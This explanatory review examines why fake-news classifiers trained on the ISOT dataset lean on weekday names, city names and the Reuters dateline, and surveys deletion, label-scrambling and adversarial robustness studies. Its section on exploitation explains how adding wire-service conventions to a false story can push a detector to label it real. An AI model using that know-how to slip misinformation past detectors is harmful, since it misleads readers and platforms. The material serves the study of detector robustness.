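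The gradient for any weight θ in the network is again (p − y) multiplied by the rate at which z changes with θ. That rate is the word's TF-IDF value in logistic regression, whereas in a transformer it depends on the whole text the model receives. In both, the labels affect the gradient only through the error term, p − y. A change that makes the model better at recognising agency prose will reduce the loss whether or not it helps the model judge truth.

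A transformer can learn a more specific version of the cue than a classifier that receives only a list of separate words. It can distinguish a weekday that follows a reporting verb from the one in "Ash Wednesday", and it can use the position of a date in the article. Verma also removed digits and punctuation from the text for his linear classifiers, so that "March 14, 2017" became "march", but kept them for DistilBERT. DistilBERT processed only the first 256 word pieces of each article, but these include the opening, where an agency report usually names the day. It outscored the linear classifiers on the random split, but it is harder to check whether it used dates to do so, because a transformer has no single weight for "wednesday" to look up.

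### Why training cannot separate truth from provenance

Verma argues that a better model would not solve the problem, because the rule researchers want is not the only one that fits the data. No publisher in ISOT has both a true story labelled true and a false story labelled false. If every Reuters report in the corpus were true and every article from a flagged website false, the rules "flag false stories" and "flag stories from these websites" would give the same answer for every training article. They would therefore have the same training loss, and training could not favour the rule about truth.

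Publisher-level labels actually make the situation worse than this, because they also cover the cases in which the two rules disagree.

| Article | Label | "Flag false stories" | "Flag stories from these websites" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Reuters report | Real | Correct | Correct |
| False story from a flagged website | Fake | Correct | Correct |
| True story from a flagged website | Fake | Counted as an error | Correct |
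| Mistaken Reuters report | Real | Counted as an error | Correct |

When labels are assigned by publisher, a classifier that recognised true stories would have a higher training loss than one that recognised publishers. Zhou and colleagues give an example from another such dataset. In September 2018 the *Daily Mail*, which the dataset counts as unreliable, reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and closely resembled that day's coverage by outlets with high ratings. It said that Moore had filed the suit in Washington "on Wednesday". The dataset still labelled it "unreliable", so a classifier trained on the report would learn to associate those words slightly more with unreliable news.

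The rule about publishers is also much easier to learn, because its clues are words that recur in thousands of articles. Verma's logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.933 after training on only 543 articles. Judging truth usually requires information from outside the article. The Senate sentence has the same words whether or not the vote took place, so a program given only that sentence cannot determine whether it is true.

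The argument concerns which rules the training loss can distinguish, so it doesn't prove that a model will rely on weekdays. Agency prose has many other distinctive features, and training on ISOT alone can't separate a rule based on weekdays from one based on those. Knowledge from a model's earlier training might also make a rule about truth easier to find. Verma accepts this possibility and claims only that the standard training he tested did not produce such a rule. If articles were labelled individually and the dataset included both true and false stories from the same publishers, a rule about truth would have a lower training loss than one based on agency style.

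### Recall of texts and publishers

A classifier can also do well by memorising training articles that reappear in the test set. In ISOT, 19.37% of test articles have an exact copy in the training set, roughly what a random split would produce. Removing exact copies took out about 6,060 of some 44,890 articles. If nearly all of these belonged to pairs, about 27% of the articles had a duplicate. With 70% of the corpus in the training set, a test article's duplicate would be there 70% of the time, which gives 19%. Researchers can avoid the overlap by removing duplicates before they split the data.

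Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 of Verma's logistic regression by only 0.70 points, but that roughly doubled its distance from a perfect score, from 0.65 to 1.35 points. Duplicates therefore matter mainly when researchers compare models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

A model can recall a publisher's label even when no articles are repeated. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models do this on the 2018 edition of NELA, the large collection with ratings of outlets. They randomly reassigned the reliability labels among the websites, so all articles from one site still shared a label, but the label was unrelated to reliability. They then trained and tested models on a random split, with the same sites in both the training and test sets. A model could do well only by recognising the sites and recalling their arbitrary labels.

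| Model and input | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45% | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22% | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94% | 95.04% |

With the full text, RoBERTa scored only about two points lower when the labels were meaningless, whereas guessing would have given 50%. Zhou and his co-authors take the similar scores as evidence that the models bypass the real task and memorise the sites. The experiment shows that RoBERTa can memorise them, but it doesn't rule out that, with the true labels, the model relied partly on features that unreliable sites share. Testing on sites absent from the training data is a more direct check.

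The scrambled labels required RoBERTa to tell many sites apart, including sites with similar styles. ISOT is much easier, because a model only has to separate Reuters from everything else. It could use the weekday in an article's first sentence as one clue.

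## How far trained detectors depend on weekday and city names

A detector can depend on a word in several senses. The word may have a large weight in the trained classifier. It may be sufficient for a high score, meaning that a program given only that word would still do well. Or it may be necessary, meaning that the score falls when researchers remove it. The agency tag in ISOT is sufficient but largely unnecessary, because a rule based on the tag alone would be almost perfect, yet a classifier trained without the tag scores almost as well as one trained with it.

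The evidence is fairly clear on how much weight trained detectors give weekday and city names, thin on whether those names alone are enough to separate fake articles from real ones, and indirect on whether detectors need them. Most of it comes from Verma's audit, a single-author preprint. He released his code, and two runs of the linear classifiers gave identical results. When he ran the pipeline on shuffled labels, it ranked a fake article above a real one 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This makes a programming error less likely, but the audit trained its classifiers on only one corpus.

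### The words with the largest weights

Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights in his logistic regression, regardless of whether a weight indicated real or fake news. He had already removed duplicate articles, the agency's name and the dateline at the start of each report. The table groups the top twenty words by type, with their ranks in brackets.

| Type | Words |
|---|---|
| Weekdays | wednesday (9), tuesday (11), thursday (14), friday (18) |
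| Places | washington (3), america (13) |
| Reporting and official titles | said (1), minister (20) |
| Web publishing | video (2), image (4), featured (6), read (7), watch (10), getty (16) |
| US politics | gop (8), obama (12), hillary (15), republican (19) |
| Other | just (5), like (17) |

The weekdays and "said" indicate real news, and the web-publishing words mostly indicate fake news. "Washington" almost certainly indicates real news too, because so many Reuters reports open with it. It ranks third even with datelines removed, so its weight must come mainly from mentions in headlines and article text.

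Monday, Saturday and Sunday are not in the top twenty. They probably rank somewhat lower, because Verma mentions "the weekday names" among the thousand heaviest words.

No month is in the top twenty either, so every month name has a smaller weight than "minister". The classifier may still use months, which could be anywhere below the twenty words Verma published. An agency report usually gives the weekday for this week's events and the month only for older or later ones, so each month name probably occurs in fewer articles than each weekday. Years could not appear because Verma had removed all digits. Thibault and colleagues found that dates predict the label in ISOT, but they used the date field, so their result doesn't show whether a text classifier uses month names.

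A word's rank also depends on how the researcher prepared the text. *Fake News and Dirty Data*, a hobbyist's analysis of the same corpus, gives a different list. Its logistic regression used 131 words and was about 93% accurate with datelines removed. The five strongest words for fake were "gop", "hill", "watch", "know" and "like", and the five strongest for real were "say", "minister", "trade", "lead" and "representative". None of the ten is a weekday or a city, although "hill" comes partly from "Capitol Hill".

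The two analyses agree on several words, including "minister", "gop", "watch" and the verb "say". But the hobbyist reduced words to their dictionary forms, removed some by hand and discarded others that failed a test of statistical significance. The weekdays may be missing from the hobbyist's list because of one of these steps or because they ranked lower. Verma's list is good evidence that one standard classifier gives weekdays large weights, but other classifiers trained on ISOT may rank them lower.

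### What a single word can do

In *The underlying data set is flawed*, Hugging Face user OliP reported that a classifier that only checks whether an article contains "reuters" is 99% accurate, and linked to an analysis on Kaggle. Verma's counts support this, since they imply 99.6% accuracy for the exact tag "(Reuters)". Accuracy for the bare word could be slightly lower because the flagged websites sometimes cite Reuters as a source without using the tag. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which proposes a new detection method, also notes that ISOT texts beginning with the agency's name were always real, and describes removing this source information before training.

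The one-word result is therefore well supported, but the word is the publisher's name. No one seems to have run an equivalent test for "wednesday" or "washington". A rule based on "wednesday" alone would miss every Reuters report that mentions only other days. A rule based on all seven weekdays would do better, but its accuracy would depend on how often the flagged websites name a day, which Verma did not publish.

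*Fake News and Dirty Data*, a hobbyist project, tested its trained classifier using only the five strongest words, all ordinary ones ("say", "minister", "gop", "hill" and "watch"). The classifier still labelled about three in four articles correctly, whereas calling every article real would have been right for 55% of them. The five words kept their weights from training with all 131, so a classifier trained on just those five might do better.

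In other datasets, people's names act as similar shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words in the titles of FakeNewsNet articles. It was about 78% accurate, while BERT, a much larger transformer, reached 81% using both the titles and the full articles. Four of the five words that pointed most strongly towards unreliable news were parts of celebrities' names ("brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer"), and the fifth was "trump". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checking sites the articles came from. Most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities, while the reliable ones had calmer titles and covered more varied subjects.

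The small gap between 78% for the keywords and 81% for BERT suggests that BERT learned little beyond the keywords, but both figures may be less impressive than they look. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) used a copy of FakeNewsNet in which 13,574 of 18,018 articles were real, so a program that called every article real would be 75% accurate. If Zhou and his co-authors used a similar mix, the keywords added only about three points to that baseline and BERT about six.

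On r/Fakeddit, the collection of Reddit posts, Zhou and colleagues' logistic regression on single words reached 86.91%, slightly above the 86.44% reported for BERT. The five words most predictive of unreliable posts included "2018" and "2019". Zhou and colleagues did not test the years separately, so how much they contributed to the score is unknown.

### What happens when the words are gone

Verma measured how much a logistic regression classifier's score depends on duplicates and on the agency tag by removing each, then both.

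| Articles used | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, with duplicates | 0.9935 | |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 | −0.70 |
| Dateline and agency name removed | 0.9886 | −0.49 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 | −1.21 |

The dateline and the agency's name alone are thus enough for a near-perfect score, but a detector can still score high without them. The half-point loss came from removing the name and the opening city together, so the city's share is unknown. All four runs left weekdays in the text.

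Verma then removed the words with the largest weights from the vocabulary, along with any word pair that contained them, and fitted the classifier to the words that remained.

| Words deleted | F1 | Distance from a perfect score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.9758 | 2.42 |
| 50 | 0.9662 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 0.9600 | 4.00 |
| 500 | 0.9383 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 | 7.37 |

The first ten words deleted include "washington" and "wednesday", and the first fifty also include "tuesday", "thursday" and "friday". Removing those fifty words lowered F1 by 1.5 points. Removing only the city and the four weekdays would probably have lowered it less, since the other 45 words include strong clues such as "said" and "video".

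No run removed only dates and places, so their separate effect is unknown. The closest test is Verma's classifier trained only on headlines. Headlines have no datelines and seldom name the day, yet this classifier reached an F1 of 0.9265, almost the same as after deleting a thousand words. A classifier can therefore score high on ISOT with very few weekday names. But the headline classifier also lacked everything else in the body of the articles, so the gap between 0.9265 and 0.9814 can't be attributed to dates.

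Verma concludes that the classifier's shortcut is a whole style of writing rather than a few individual words. The score fell gradually as he deleted words, but it should have collapsed suddenly if a few words had given the labels away. His changes to the features also support this conclusion. Nine variants, which differed in vocabulary size, word weighting and the use of word pairs, all scored between 0.9773 and 0.9835. A vocabulary of 5,000 words and pairs did slightly better than one of 50,000.

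The results show that the clues are widely spread, but "register" may be too narrow a name for them. "Minister", "obama" and "hillary" have as much to do with subject matter as with style, and the deletion test can't separate the two. Elsewhere in the paper, Verma describes the scores as measuring how easily one can separate sources and topics, which fits the evidence better. The decline is also steeper than it first appears, since after a thousand deletions the classifier is about four times as far from a perfect score as it was at the start.

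*SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, includes an experiment that kept the publisher constant. The researchers took a neural network that was 99.5% accurate on ISOT and tested it on 100 true Reuters articles, after editing half of them to make them untrue. All the articles came from the same agency, so house style could no longer separate the classes, and the network's accuracy dropped to 50.7%. It also failed to distinguish true from untrue articles in a similar set from *The New York Times*.

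The network labelled articles true less often in the Reuters set than in the *Times* set, whereas a classifier that simply treated Reuters style as a sign of truth should have done the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that the network could not detect the false edits, but not which clues the network had used on ISOT. It also did not test weekdays or cities separately.

### Why replaceable words can still matter

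The deletion curve shows how well a classifier can do if it never had the weekday names. A detector in use has already learned weights for those names and will apply them to every article where the names appear, so the curve does not prove that weekdays are harmless.

Suppose again that "washington" and "wednesday" always appear together in the training articles and each has a weight of −3. If a researcher deletes "wednesday" from the data and trains a new classifier, "washington" will take over almost all of the combined weight of −6. The test-set score will hardly change, which makes "wednesday" look unimportant. But if the researcher deletes "wednesday" from one article and runs the edited article through the original detector, the article loses half of the two words' contribution. Retraining tests whether the word is replaceable, while editing the article tests whether the original detector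 uses it.

Several such words together can change a verdict. With the invented weight of −6 from the earlier example, one weekday contributed −0.23 to the score of a full-length article. If "washington" and two weekdays each contribute that much, the total is −0.69. This would lower an article's probability of being fake from 66% to about 49%, and the classifier would label it real. A probability of 95% would fall only to about 90%, so that article would still be labeled fake.

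F1 can hide such cases because it summarises thousands of articles. Most ISOT articles contain many clues that point to the same label, so removing one or two rarely changes the prediction. An article from an unfamiliar outlet may mix agency and web phrases, which makes a weekday more likely to decide the label. The deletion test used only ISOT articles, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

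Verma did not run a counterfactual test on weekdays and cities, which would measure the dependence more directly. He also did not run the deletion test on DistilBERT, which had the highest score in the audit and has no list of word weights to inspect. The evidence for a large dependence on weekdays therefore comes from a simple classifier, and it is unknown whether DistilBERT shares that dependence.

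### Evidence from other collections

Weekday names should be less useful in a collection with many publishers in each class than they are in ISOT. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers studied such a collection, NELA-GT-2019, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*. It contains 1.12 million articles that 260 sources published in 2019, and each article has its publisher's label. They trained a logistic regression on 13,000 of these articles, half from reliable sources and half from unreliable ones. The model was 83.75% accurate on articles from the same sources.

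Bašić and her co-authors list the 50 most important words and phrases in this classifier. Many are names of publishers. "Tass", the Russian state news agency, is third, and "ap", for the Associated Press, is seventh. Others include "natural news", "breitbart" and "cnn". The list contains no weekday, month or US city, but it does include "2019" and "moscow", which ranks 42nd. They do not discuss either word.

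"Moscow" may well be a leftover from datelines. Tass reports often open with the city, the date and the agency's name, and the phrase "tass the" is 44th on the list. The software produces that phrase when it strips the punctuation between a dateline ending in the agency's name and a first sentence beginning with "The". The year probably distinguishes the classes because some publishers write it out and others leave it out. It cannot separate an earlier class from a later one, as it might in ISOT, because all the articles date from 2019.

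Bašić and colleagues also analysed the same classifier with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. SHAP's top 50 words included neither "2019" nor "moscow", and it missed nearly all the publishers' names. A SHAP explanation without date or place words is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores them.

The published word lists can be set side by side, although they differ in length and in how the researchers prepared the text.

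| Collection | Study | Words or phrases listed | Date words | Place words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Verma | 20 | wednesday, tuesday, thursday, friday | washington, america |
| ISOT | *Fake News and Dirty Data* | 10 | None | hill (in part) |
| FakeNewsNet, titles | Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 2018 | None |
| r/Fakeddit | Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 2018, 2019 | None |
| NELA-GT-2019 | Bašić and colleagues | 50 | 2019 | moscow |

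Weekdays appear only in Verma's list. The other three collections all include years, and one of them also includes a city. Dates and places in the broad sense are therefore a recurring clue, but only one analysis of one corpus supports the finding about weekdays.

Two recent papers on dataset bias offer less evidence about dates and places than their general conclusions might suggest. In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo write that detectors often exploit names and topics that recur in their training data, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. In their experiment, they gave 184 articles to four language models from 2024 and told the models to judge only the writing, without using factual knowledge.

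Llama 3.1 was 92.9% accurate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2%, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 stayed below 70%, mainly because they called most true articles fake. Gambarra and colleagues see these results as support for the view that earlier detectors scored highly because of peculiarities in the datasets. That is possible, but Llama did well, and the true articles came from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, so style could have helped here too. The experiment did not vary dates or places. In the annotations, only two of 151 false passages were false because they misused the name of a person, place or institution, so a wrong place name rarely made a story false in this small sample.

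Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on ISOT and two other collections. The table gives the accuracy and macro F1.

| Test collection | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A Kaggle fake-news collection | 0.548 | 0.354 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.285 | 0.224 |

The two low scores are about what the model would get if it gave every article the same label. If that label is right for a share a of the articles, the class it always chooses has precision a and recall 1, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). The other class has an F1 of zero, so macro F1, the average of the two, is a/(1 + a). An accuracy of 0.548 would then give a macro F1 of 0.354, the value in the table, and an accuracy of 0.285 would give 0.222, close to the reported 0.224.

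The model therefore seems to have given almost every article in both collections the same label. In FakeNewsNet that label must have been fake, because most of its articles are real and the model mislabelled most of them. A classifier that had learned to recognise Reuters and label everything else fake would be expected to behave this way. Kishi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute the failure to the writing style of ISOT's sources.

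They did not test weekdays or cities, however, and they do not mention removing the Reuters tag when they describe how they cleaned the text. If the tag remained, the model could have reached its near-perfect score on ISOT by relying on it, and the tag's absence from other datasets could by itself explain why performance collapsed on them.

Their comparison of two years of NELA has a similar limitation. A model trained on the 2019 edition had a macro F1 of 0.787 on held-out articles from that edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition. Outdated names and events may have contributed to the drop. But the number of sources also rose from 261 to 519, and the share of articles labelled fake rose from 22% to 52%, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from words tied to a date.

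## How the dependence can be exploited

If a detector counts weekdays, city names and news agency names towards "real", a forger can easily add them to a false story without changing what it claims. The detector may also wrongly reject real articles from outlets that don't write like a news agency, because those articles lack these words.

### An invented example

Suppose a logistic regression gives an article a score z of +1.2, which is a 77% probability of being fake, so the detector flags it. Someone then adds the conventions of a wire report, such as a dateline, weekdays and "said" after each quotation. If these additions lower z by 1.8, to −0.6, the probability falls to 35% and the detector classifies the article as real, although its central claim is still false.

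A change of −1.8 divides the predicted odds that an article is fake by about six, whatever the starting point, so an article rated 99% likely to be fake would fall only to about 94%. The added words get an article classified as real only if the rest of its text leaves the classification fairly uncertain.

The same scoring can also cause a detector to flag an honest newspaper's report. Suppose a news agency and a local paper both report a council vote accurately. The local reporter writes "last night" and leaves out the city because readers already know it. If the agency's version scores −0.6 and omitting these conventions adds 1.8, the local version scores +1.2 and the detector flags it.

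### What one inserted word can do

A single weekday is unlikely to have an effect of −1.8 in a long article. In the earlier calculation, "wednesday", with a weight of −6, contributed −0.23 in a full-length article, so reaching −1.8 would take about eight different words of that strength. In the Senate sentence alone, the same word contributed −0.90, so two such words would be enough.

The vector normalisation in Verma's formula gives a word less weight in a longer text, so the classification of a headline or social media post is easier to change than that of a long report.

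Repeating the word doesn't help much either, because the formula uses the logarithm of the count. Ten mentions of "wednesday" in the full-length article would contribute about −0.77, compared with −2.3 if the formula used the raw count.

These limits apply to classifiers that normalise their inputs in this way. In a convolutional network, a single phrase can affect the result more, however long the article is, as the leftover footer words did in O'Brien's *Guardian* example. She deleted the words instead of adding them, so her test illustrates the harm to honest articles more directly than how a forger could exploit the classifier.

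### Cues that researchers induce or inject

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined how readily detectors learn cues that have nothing to do with truth. They used 14 existing benchmarks and two new datasets, with at most 1,000 texts from each. The seven detectors fall into three groups:

- Mistral and Llama 3, two large language models that received only a prompt and no training on the datasets.
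- BERT and DeBERTa, two transformers that turned the texts into vectors for a small trained classifier.
- CMTR, DISC and CATCH, which use summaries or causal methods intended to reduce the influence of irrelevant features.

For the induced shortcuts, Wan and his co-authors left the texts unchanged and divided each dataset into training and test sets according to one of four features: sentiment, subjective or neutral style, topic, and perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In the training set, one value of the feature always went with real news and the other with fake news. In the test set, they reversed the pairing. For comparison, they also trained on random samples of the same size.

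The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy in per cent, averaged with equal weight over the datasets. The sentiment row leaves out one dataset that has no usable comparison.

| Feature | Random training sample | Pairing reversed in the test | Largest fall on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81.3 | 57.4 | 90.0 to 30.0 |
| Style | 82.2 | 72.9 | 97.8 to 14.1 |
| Topic | 82.0 | 72.9 | 80.7 to 35.1 |
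| Perplexity | 80.8 | 54.2 | 96.0 to 26.0 |

Results varied widely around the averages, with accuracy unchanged on some datasets and higher on a few. Many of the test sets were tiny because few texts had the required combination of feature and label. The largest contained 92 texts, and two contained two each. Wan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the best result, which does not solve the problem of small test sets.

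To inject shortcuts, the researchers had Llama 3 rewrite the texts, which kept the test sets at their normal size. The explicit rewrites made a text positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in vocabulary. In others, the model was told to write as a young or elderly person, or as a man or a woman. A further set used three general prompts, such as a request to paraphrase. The researchers again tied each version to one label in training and reversed the link in the test. The table gives the average accuracy over all 16 datasets, in per cent.

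| Injected cue | Mistral | Llama 3 | BERT | DeBERTa | CMTR | DISC | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| General rewriting | 52.6 | 54.8 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| Sentiment | 51.9 | 52.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 17.0 |
| Tone | 54.3 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Word choice | 54.3 | 56.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 16.1 |
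| Author's age | 54.5 | 53.8 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Author's gender | 53.0 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so an accuracy of 6.4% means DeBERTa followed the injected cue almost every time. The cues for age and gender had little effect, probably because the rewriting failed. Three annotators could not tell which kind of author each version was supposed to come from.

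Wan and colleagues conclude that language models without task-specific training are robust to shortcuts. But those models never saw the manipulated training data, so they could not learn the false link from it. They were also only slightly better than guessing to begin with.

The experiments show how readily a detector learns a cue when nearly all the training data supports it. They don't measure how often a forger could fool an existing detector, because a forger normally controls the new article but not the training data. Accuracy changed only slightly when the researchers used ordinary random splits of the rewritten texts.

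None of the induced or injected cues is a date, a place or a source. Topic comes closest, but the researchers divided it into two broad groups, with sports and health in one and politics and crime in the other. Dates and places do appear in the two new datasets, which consist of correct and incorrect answers to questions such as when someone last walked on the Moon. There the date is the fact in dispute, and the detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The Reuters tag in ISOT has almost as strong a link with the label as the injected cues, so a detector trained with the tag left in might fail just as badly on false stories that carry it. Wan and colleagues did not test this. (The paper also proposes rewriting texts to weaken such cues.)

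### Tests that change the facts

Other researchers have tested already-trained detectors on edited articles. If an edit makes a true story false, a detector that classifies stories by whether they are true should change its label.

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested Fakebox, a ready-made detector whose developer reported more than 95% accuracy. They are a different group from the one that scrambled the labels in NELA. Fakebox scores an article's content from 0 to 1 by how much it reads like real news. It labels content scoring above 0.6 "impartial" and content scoring below 0.4 "biased".

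The researchers edited real articles by hand. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered its score by only 0.0073. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "a policeman was shot by the gangster", left the score unchanged. Merging two unrelated articles, which scored 0.7151 and 0.7652, produced one that scored 0.8585. The researchers considered times and places open to distortion too, but gave no separate result for them. They reported individual cases and no overall success rate, so the test shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

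Their baseline test is better evidence on the harm to honest writers. Fakebox labelled 1,159 of 3,171 real articles impartial, 1,477 biased and 535 unsure. Excluding the unsure cases, it flagged 56% as biased. Zhou, Guan and their co-authors noticed that many of the flagged articles did not read like professional journalism and seemed to come from ordinary people writing about social issues. Words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump" also appeared to count against an article. The researchers did not check whether missing datelines or weekdays contributed.

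In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) made similar edits on a larger scale. They trained BERT classifiers on LIAR, the collection of political statements, and on a Kaggle collection of news from the 2016 election. They then used a script to negate sentences, replaced politicians in true statements with members of the opposing party, and removed strong adverbs such as "totally" from fake statements. The last of these edits should not change the verdict.

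| Edit | Correct response | Verdicts changed, LIAR | Verdicts changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | Change | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap politicians between parties | Change | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove strong adverbs | No change | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The Kaggle classifier was 98.8% accurate on unedited articles but changed its prediction on only 0.3% of them after negation. The LIAR classifier changed its predictions more often, but it was only 57.5% accurate before any edits. Its stability when adverbs were removed is weak evidence of robustness, since both classifiers tended to keep their predictions regardless of the edit.

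Flores and Hao also estimated how much each word contributed to the Kaggle classifier's output. Names that occurred only once or twice, such as "Sanford" and "Jody", had some of the most extreme values, while "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero. Flores and Hao suggest that common names appear in many kinds of publication, which weakens any link with one label. By the same reasoning, a city that rarely makes the news could be a stronger cue in a particular article than a capital that appears often.

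### Tests that change only the wording

Someone spreading a false story will usually keep its message and change the wording. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates this. It covers four tasks and includes eight automatic editing methods. The classifiers attacked were BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions.

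The table shows results for one of the strongest methods, BERT-ATTACK, which replaces selected words with likely alternatives from a language model. Each percentage is the share of correctly flagged texts that the classifier classified as credible after editing.

| Task | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| News bias, labelled by outlet | 95% | 96% |
| Propaganda | 79% | 94% |
| Fact-checking against supplied evidence | 62% | 85% |
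| Rumours | 69% | 95% |

The task with publisher-level labels was the easiest to attack. Przybyła and his co-authors suggest that length may be one reason, because changing one word of a long article seldom affects its overall message. A classifier can also do well on this task by recognising style, which an attacker can change without altering the main claims.

The attacks had advantages that a real forger might lack. The method had access to the classifier's numerical score and could make as many attempts as it needed, on average 754 per article against BERT in the news-bias task. The classifiers were also fairly weak, with F1 scores of about 0.7 on that task. Among the 80 most successful edits against the BiLSTM, 20 from each task, the researchers judged that 14 had substantially changed the meaning, though only one of those was in the news-bias task.

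In one example, changing "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a single sentence reversed the BiLSTM's verdict on an article of more than 400 words about the Syrian war. But the software had searched for an edit that would reverse the verdict, and the city's name stayed in the text, so the example doesn't show much about how place names usually influence the model.

More recent tests use language models to rewrite whole articles. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) focuses on sentiment, while *MANTIS* (2026) combines changes in writing style, emotion and framing. The *MANTIS* rewrites make fake articles resemble mainstream reporting, neutral prose or public information, and make real articles resemble tabloid stories, emotional prose or attention-seeking posts. The test therefore covers both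 fake articles passing as real and real articles being flagged as fake, although the published results combine the two.

The main measure in *MANTIS* is the share of initially correctly classified articles that are misclassified after at least one of the three rewrites. The test sets came from FakeNewsNet and contained 90 articles about politics and 1,584 about entertainment.

| Detectors | Politics | Entertainment |
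|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned transformers | 15.0–18.6% | 15.2–17.8% |
| Seven language models without further training | 20.9–46.2% | 9.6–34.9% |
| SheepDog, trained to resist changes of style | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent, trained to resist changes of sentiment | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| The MANTIS detector | 7.5% | 5.1% |

These results count against Wan and colleagues' conclusion that prompted language models are robust. The smaller Llama 3.1, for example, misclassified after rewriting 46% of the political articles that it had first classified correctly. The low failure rates of some language models on entertainment news are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because rewriting rarely changes the output of a detector that gives nearly every article the same label. One of these models had an accuracy of 54% and a macro F1 of only 44%, which suggests that it labeled most articles the same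 way.

*MANTIS* also uses four sets of political articles from the earlier SheepDog study, in which real news imitates unreliable publishers and fake news imitates reliable ones. Of these tests, this one comes closest to copying an agency's house style. The three specially trained detectors in the table lost about 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy.

### No test of the dateline alone

The robustness tests differ in what they change and in how they treat dates and places.

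| Study | What changes | Facts or wording | Dates and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Guan and colleagues | Details, who did what, causes | Facts | No separate result |
| Flores and Hao | Negations, politicians' names | Facts | Not tested |
| Flores and Hao | Strong adverbs | Wording | Not tested |
| Przybyła and colleagues | Characters, words or sentences | Mostly wording | Only incidental changes |
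| Wan and colleagues | Sentiment, tone, vocabulary, supposed author | Wording | Not tested |
| *MANTIS* | Style, emotion, framing | Wording | Kept the same |

None of these studies adds a weekday, a city or a dateline to an article and leaves everything else unchanged. In *MANTIS*, the instructions for mainstream style require the rewriting model to keep existing dates and locations and forbid it to add a dateline, a byline or a source. This makes sense for a benchmark that must preserve an article's claims, since "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" is a claim about where the report came from. But the test therefore leaves out one of the easiest parts of agency style to copy.

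The tests make it plausible that adding wire-service conventions could change some verdicts, but the −1.8 in the example is invented and no measurement corresponds to it. A counterfactual test on weekdays and datelines could measure the actual effect.

### Whether a named source is fair evidence

One can defend a detector that trusts the Reuters tag. Readers rely on an agency's record because they cannot check every story themselves, and a program that has only the text cannot check them either. If an agency's reports are false less often than other articles, its name is evidence that a report is true, though not proof. The source should not decide the verdict, however, under Flores and Hao's stricter premise that an ideal detector should judge what an article says and how it relates to the facts, not its superficial features.

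The stricter view is demanding for a program that cannot consult anything outside the article. The more practical objection is that nobody has authenticated the dateline. The agency's track record applies only to reports it published, but the detector processes only the article's text, and anyone can type a dateline.

How much this matters depends on how often forgers use datelines. Take the earlier example, in which half the articles come from an agency, and 1% of the agency's articles and 10% of the others are false. Suppose that every agency article has a dateline and that no true article from another outlet does.

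| False stories from other outlets with a forged dateline | Share false among articles with a dateline | Share false among articles without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Half | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| All | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The dateline is useful as long as few forgers copy it. Once about half of them do, it is almost useless to the detector, and if all of them do, a detector that relies on it does worse than one that ignores it. A detector trained on ISOT would have little chance to learn this, because almost none of the fake articles in ISOT contain the dateline.

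If the detector could verify the publisher, only 1% of the articles it attributed to the agency would be false, however many datelines others forged. Fakebox, for instance, scores an article's web domain separately from its text, so adding an agency's name to a story doesn't change the domain score. The domain doesn't always identify the source, though, because many newspapers republish agency reports on their own sites. The dateline is still useful for those articles because, unlike a weekday name, it names an agency whose archive a platform can search for the report before giving the dateline any weight.

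## What happens on other publishers, topics and years

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without editing articles, by training a detector on one set of publishers, topics or years and testing it on another. If its score falls, the detector was relying on something that changed between the two sets. Identifying that feature is often hard because a new publisher or period usually brings many changes at once.

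### What each kind of split can reveal

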